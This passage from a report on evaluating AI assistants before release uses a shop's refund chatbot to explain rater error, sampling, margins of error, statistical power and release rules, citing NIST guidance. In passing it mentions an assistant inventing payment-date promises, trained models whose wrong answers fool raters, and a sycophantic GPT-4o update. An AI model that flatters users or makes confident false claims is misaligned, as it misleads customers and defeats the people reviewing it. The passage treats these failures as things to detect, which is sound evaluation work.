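People can also like an answer that serves them badly. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment gave high ratings to conversations that left them less willing to make peace with someone. Although the ratings accurately reflected how participants felt about the answers, they were a poor guide to whether the advice was good.

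### Remedies and what they cost

Raters can miss errors even when they are shown the source. Wen and colleagues' readers had the passage in front of them and still approved about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but the readers had only three minutes. Every group had the passage, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The refund policy takes only seconds to read, so the shop should show it to raters. With a long document, a team could show only the relevant paragraph, but raters would then miss an exception on another page.

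Checking claim by claim makes it harder for a rater to rely on a general impression. Li and Chaturvedi tested this with three model judges on news summaries. An ordinary judge, which explained its reasoning and then scored consistency with the source, had a CorrGap of 12.0 to 22.4. FactScore, a method that splits a summary into small claims and counts how many the source supports, had a CorrGap of 5.0 to 5.9, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The test covered only consistency and used no human raters, but people would probably benefit too, because a single claim such as "payment takes five working days" has little style to sway them. Checking this way is slow, however. If each reply contains five claims and each claim takes 20 seconds to check, 200 replies take more than five and a half hours.

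Broader yes-or-no questions don't offer the same protection. With the *CheckEval* checklists, CorrGap fell on news summaries but rose on chat replies for all three judges. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most factual errors, even though they were asked a yes-or-no question about them. Having workers look for specific errors before giving an overall score was an inexpensive improvement, as the errors were then more closely related to that score. This shows that the errors they found counted for more, but not that they found more of them.

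More time should help if raters spend it checking. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from people with no time limit, so careful readers can apparently find them. But the researchers didn't compare different time limits. Their students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. Giving the readers 15 minutes instead of three would cost five times as much at the same hourly rate, and the extra time wouldn't help anyone who spent it rereading the model's argument.

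Expert reviewers may help less than Hosking and colleagues' results suggest. Their experts found errors in 24.6% of assertive answers and their crowd workers in 2.2%, but the experts were the researchers themselves, and the difference may reflect care more than expertise. The experienced student programmers in Wen and colleagues' study and the academics in Oliveira and colleagues' study missed errors. For the payment date, the best expert is still the employee in accounts, who already knows the answer and can reject the five-day promise in seconds, however confident it sounds.

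Changing the instructions is an easy way to have tone judged separately from content, but it did little for model judges. Li and Chaturvedi told three judges to ignore every quality except the one they were scoring. Average CorrGap rose slightly for two of them, from 18.3 to 18.6 and from 16.1 to 16.3, and fell from 16.4 to 16.1 for the third. Scoring each quality in its own pass, instead of all at once, helped two judges and hurt the other. Another method used a model to delete irrelevant remarks from the judge's reasoning before the judge gave its score. This lowered average CorrGap by about 2 points for each judge, but required extra processing for every other quality.

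None of these tests involved people, who may follow such instructions better or worse than models do. A team that has different people check facts and tone could give the fact-checker a plain list of the reply's claims, without the greeting or condolences. Whoever writes the list has to preserve each claim's meaning, because "payment may take five days" and "payment takes five days" need different verdicts.

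AI-written critiques point raters to possible faults that they would otherwise have to find themselves. According to Wen and colleagues, a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but most research on AI assistance for raters hasn't. A critique can also mislead. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues, which found that people rely too much on a model's explanations when these are convincing but wrong. Raters may also have deferred to GPT-4o in the TREC evaluation, where they agreed with it more often after seeing its label.

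A critique takes little effort to produce, but someone has to check whether it is right. Before adopting critiques, the shop could give the returns manager 50 replies with known faults and critiques of each, some of them deliberately wrong. She would record her verdict on each reply before and after reading its critique. The shop could then count the faults she caught only with help and the correct verdicts she abandoned because of a critique.

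## How much review is enough before wide release

Even a reviewer who never missed a fault could read only a fraction of a system's answers. If the returns manager reads 50 of the refund assistant's replies and finds nothing wrong, the assistant may still send thousands of bad ones. A team has to work out what it can conclude from a small sample with no faults, and decide who makes the final decision if the numbers look good but an experienced colleague is still worried.

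### What 50 clean replies show

Suppose the manager picked the 50 replies at random. If a share p of all the assistant's replies are faulty, the chance that n random replies include no faulty ones is:

chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5.8% of a model's replies are faulty, a reviewer who reads 50 has a 5% chance of finding no faulty ones. At any higher rate, she would find at least one more than 95% of the time, so if she finds none, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of replies gives nearly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, and apply it to samples of more than 30.

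The same formula gives the chance of catching a fault that affects 1 reply in 200:

| Random replies read | Highest plausible fault rate if all are good | Chance of seeing a 1-in-200 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 39% |
| 300 | 1% | 78% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99% |

The manager would probably miss this fault when reading 50 replies, yet it would spoil 5,000 replies in a million. The percentages in the table apply to both a small shop and a national tax service, but the number of mistakes grows with the number of replies. The shop might send 10,000 replies a year and could correct the resulting 50 mistakes by honouring each refund. A service with ten million replies would make 50,000 mistakes at the same rate, so it needs to read more answers to rule out much rarer faults.

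The rule also assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. If the manager notices only 80% of them, the rule's upper limit on the fault rate after 50 apparently clean replies is 3 / (50 × 0.8), or 7.5%.

Some statisticians think people rely too much on these upper limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. For example, the shop may have found 40 faulty replies among 1,000 from its old assistant, a rate of 4% with an upper limit of about 5%. If it checked 50 replies from a new version and found no faults, the upper limit would be 6%. A manager who compared the limits would keep the old version, although the new one is probably better.

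The paper recommends Bayesian estimates, which combine the new results with what the team already knew. This uses more of the evidence but makes the estimate depend on how relevant the earlier knowledge is. A new model may fail in ways the old one didn't, and a manager who is keen to launch could easily start from an optimistic assumption. The shop should therefore also report the limit calculated from the new results alone.

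### Margins of error

Most reviews do find some faults, and the team then needs to know how far the observed rate could be from the true one. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed share and n is the number of answers. If GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy comes from the 1,338 app-pilot questions that the Government Digital Service reviewed, its margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,338), or about 1.6 percentage points either way. In the same pilot's survey, 73% of respondents considered the assistant useful, but with only 45 replies the margin is about 13 points, so the true figure could be from 60% to 86% even if they were typical of all users.

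Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviewed answers. A measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of about 8 points with 50 answers and about 4 points with 200.

Asking the same questions repeatedly is no substitute for asking new ones. Suppose the shop runs each of its 50 saved questions 20 times, for 1,000 replies. If the assistant always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, the repeats add no information, and at 90% accuracy the margin for other customers' questions is still about 8 points. Applying the formula to all 1,000 replies gives 1.9 points, which is too small because it treats them as replies to 1,000 different questions.

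NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates performance on a fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population. The fixed-set figure is enough to check whether a prompt edit broke any saved questions, but a team deciding whether to release needs the figure for the wider population.

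NIST also shows how to split the variation in scores into variation between repeated answers to the same question and variation between questions. Several models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical arguments. On the table questions, their repeated answers were more consistent, but their scores varied more from question to question than on the logic questions. If the refund assistant's faults follow this pattern, the shop should add new questions instead of repeating old ones.

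### How many ratings it takes to detect an improvement

Teams often review a new version to find out whether it is better than the old one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains that small comparisons often lack the statistical power to answer this. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

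Suppose 65% of customers would prefer the new refund replies if they saw both versions. Card and colleagues show that a test with 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, while one with 25 people would detect it only about 30% of the time. Smaller preferences require far more people. These are approximate numbers for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, with each person choosing once:

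| Share who really prefer the new version | People needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

A small test can also exaggerate how often people prefer the new version. With 25 people, the new version has to win at least 18 choices, or 72%, for the result to be significant. If its true share is 65%, every significant result in its favour will therefore overstate that share.

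For pass-or-fail checks, Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. That is about right if the pass rate is already near 90%, but detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 cases per version.

Giving both versions the same questions can greatly reduce the number of answers reviewers have to read. McNemar's test, the standard method for such pairs, uses only the questions on which one version passes and the other fails. Suppose the new version alone passes on 6% of questions and the old version alone passes on 1%. About 220 questions would be enough to detect this 5-point difference. If each version got separate questions, detecting a rise in the pass rate from 90% to 95% would take about 435 questions per version.

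Rating scales need large samples too, because raters differ in how strict they are. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, 100 outputs or fewer were rated, and three ratings per output was most common. The researchers then simulated experiments with realistic differences between raters and between outputs. With 100 outputs and three ratings each, a typical experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's lead over clinicians in the diabetes study was about that large, but most prompt edits will have a much smaller effect.

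Even when raters and outputs varied less, detecting a difference of 0.2 points across 100 outputs took at least 10 ratings per output. A shop with three raters is therefore unlikely to learn from scale scores whether a slightly warmer greeting helped.

### Choosing which answers to read

All of these formulas assume random samples, so to estimate how often the assistant fails, the shop should draw real customer messages at random. Before release, the shop has no chatbot conversations to sample, so it can use past emails to customer service, although people may write differently to a chatbot.

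Random samples often miss rare problems. If 1 customer in 500 mentions a death, a random sample of 300 messages has a 55% chance of including no such message. The shop should therefore also seek out risky messages, such as those from bereaved customers or people who have lost their receipts. Commey recommends pairs of questions that sound alike but need different answers, such as how to return a damaged item and how to return one after a change of mind. An assistant that matches a question to the nearest familiar phrase may give both customers the same instructions.

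The shop must not simply add the two kinds of sample together. Suppose risky messages make up 5% of the total. Staff read replies to 200 random ordinary messages and find 4 faulty, then read replies to 200 random risky messages and find 40 faulty. The combined rate is 44 out of 400, or 11%, but it greatly exaggerates the problem because half the sample came from a group that sends only 5% of the messages. The shop needs to weight each group by its share of messages:

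overall fault rate = (0.95 × 2%) + (0.05 × 20%) = 2.9%

The separate figures are worth reporting too, because an overall rate of 2.9% may look acceptable even when one in five risky messages gets a faulty reply.

Weighting works here because staff picked messages at random within each group. It wouldn't work for messages that colleagues invented to trip up the assistant, because nobody knows how often customers would send similar ones.

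### Four release rules

After the review, someone has to turn the results into a decision. Imagine that the shop reads 200 random replies from its new assistant and finds these faults:

| Quality | Fault | Faulty replies | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Explains refunds to someone who wants an exchange | 2 | 99% |
| Completeness | Leaves out the receipt | 4 | 98% |
| Groundedness | Promises a payment date | 6 | 97% |
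| Tone | Sounds stiff | 24 | 88% |

The shop could apply any of four rules to these results:

| Rule | Condition for release | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Average pass rate of at least 95% | 95.5% | Release |
| Limit for each quality | At least 90% for tone and 95% for the others | Tone is at 88% | Hold |
| Severity-weighted count | No more than 100 points, with 5 for a serious fault and 1 for a minor one | 12 × 5 + 24 × 1 = 84 | Release |
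| Veto | No objection from either of two named reviewers | The returns manager objects to the missing receipts | Hold |

The average is easy to calculate and useful for comparing versions. But a team can raise it by improving something trivial, and the missing receipts lower it by only half a percentage point.

Separate limits prevent a strong quality from hiding a weak one, but in this example they delay the release over the less serious problem. The shop would hold the release because of stiff wording, make the greetings warmer, and then launch an assistant that leaves out the receipt in 2% of replies. Over a million replies, 20,000 customers might lose their refunds. The completeness limit is too lenient for such a serious fault.

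The shop should also allow for the margin of error. Tone passed in 88% of replies, with a margin of about 4.5 points, so the true pass rate could be above the 90% limit. With 4 missing receipts in 200, the true fault rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%. For serious faults, it makes sense to compare the limit with the high end of that range.

A severity-weighted count lets the shop treat a missing receipt as worse than a stiff sentence, but the choice of weights can change the release decision. If a missing receipt counted for 10 points instead of 5, the total would be 104 and the shop would hold the release. The shop should set the weights before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, someone who wants to launch may argue for a weight of 5 because it allows the release.

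A veto lets an experienced reviewer act on problems the scores don't cover, which OpenAI promised to allow after its sycophantic update. But a nervous reviewer may block every launch, and a junior one may not dare to block any. The team can reduce both risks by asking reviewers to include at least one saved reply with each objection and describe what would have to change. If the owner overrules an objection, she should write down why.

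A combination would probably work best for the shop. It could allow no missing receipts or invented promises in the sample, set looser limits for tone and relevance, and give two people a veto. The average would then be useful for comparing versions but wouldn't affect the decision to release.

Whichever rule the shop picks, it can't keep testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose the assistant leaves out the receipt in 2% of replies, and the shop will release it if a random sample of 100 replies contains no errors. The assistant has a 13% chance of passing on the first attempt. If the shop makes a cosmetic change after each failure and draws a new sample, the assistant has about a 51% chance of passing within five attempts, even though it is no better. After a failure, the team should find the cause and show that the fix works before drawing another sample.

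### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant US guidance is the voluntary generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). NIST asks organisations to set minimum performance thresholds, review them when deciding whether to deploy, and have a plan for halting a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The profile leaves the thresholds to each organisation, so a shop has to decide for itself how many refund replies to read before release.

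Several of NIST's recommendations concern the quality of the evidence. NIST tells organisations not to generalise from narrow or anecdotal tests, and to check the sources and citations in a system's outputs before and after release. People who run structured feedback exercises should not be directly involved in developing the same model. The results should reach the people with authority to approve the release. The organisation also needs to agree how much weight to give those results, as the GPT-4o launch showed.

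NIST says that tests before deployment may be inadequate or poorly matched to real use, and that large field tests can help estimate how likely different harms are.

NIST added more specialised documents in 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on automated tests, was open for comment until the end of March. That month, NIST researchers also published a report on monitoring systems after deployment, which describes a growing need for such monitoring in real-world settings. In August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design an assessment around their own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The comment period for this draft ended on 6 October.

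Companies in regulated industries may face closer checks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in customer service. The framework has sections on testing, human control and risk classification. A bank with an assistant like the shop's should expect to explain its review to an examiner.

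### A review plan for the refund assistant

The plan below is for a shop that can spare a few employees for several days and wants to be fairly sure that fewer than 1% of replies leave out the receipt. The owner makes the final decision. The returns manager and an employee from accounts, neither of whom helped build the assistant, can each veto the release.

| Stage | Sample | Reviewers | What stops the release |
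|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for faults | 60 difficult messages, including bereavements, lost receipts, exchanges and repeated demands for a payment date | Returns manager, accounts employee and two customer service staff | Any missing receipt, invented promise or wrong deadline |
| 2. Estimate the fault rate | 300 random past messages, plus 20 replies to bereaved customers | Returns manager and accounts employee for facts; 10 recently bereaved volunteers for tone | Any serious factual fault, or an average tone score below 3 out of 5 |
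| 3. Supervised use | The next 700 customer messages | Customer service staff, who approve or correct each reply before sending it | Any serious fault in a draft |
| 4. Limited release | 2,000 customers chosen at random | A tested model judge for every reply; staff for flagged replies and 200 random ones | Five replies with the same serious fault, or more failed refund claims than among other customers |

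The shop begins by confirming that the policy document is current and writing down all four stopping rules. In stage 1, staff look for faults and don't calculate a rate. When they find a fault, the team fixes the cause, then tries the original message and several similar new ones.

In stage 2, both fact-checkers read all 300 replies, which takes each of them about six hours at the 73 seconds per reply that Rashkin and colleagues' raters needed. If they find no missing receipts, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The strict rule will sometimes hold back a good assistant, since one that leaves out the receipt once in 1,000 replies has a 26% chance of failing. One that leaves it out once in 100 replies has a 95% chance. The shop accepts the extra work because a wrong release could cost customers their money.

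Stage 3 uses real messages, but an employee protects customers by reading every reply before it goes out. If nobody changes the assistant and none of the 700 drafts is missing a receipt, the shop has 1,000 clean replies across the two stages, and the upper limit falls to about 0.3%. That figure depends on staff reading carefully, which becomes harder after hundreds of good drafts. The team should slip in a few drafts with known faults and check that staff catch them.

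By stage 4, customers receive replies that nobody has checked, so the shop honours any promise the assistant makes and contacts everyone who gets a seriously wrong answer. The limit of five allows for an occasional mistake. Suppose the judge catches 80% of missing receipts and staff confirm each one it catches. An assistant that leaves out the receipt once in 200 replies would reach the limit about 90% of the time, compared with only about 2% for one that leaves it out once in 1,000.

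After wide release, staff read 100 random replies a week. A new fault that affects 1 reply in 200 has a 39% chance of turning up in the first week and a 95% chance within six weeks. Whenever the shop changes the model, the prompt or the refund policy, it repeats the first two stages before customers see the new version.
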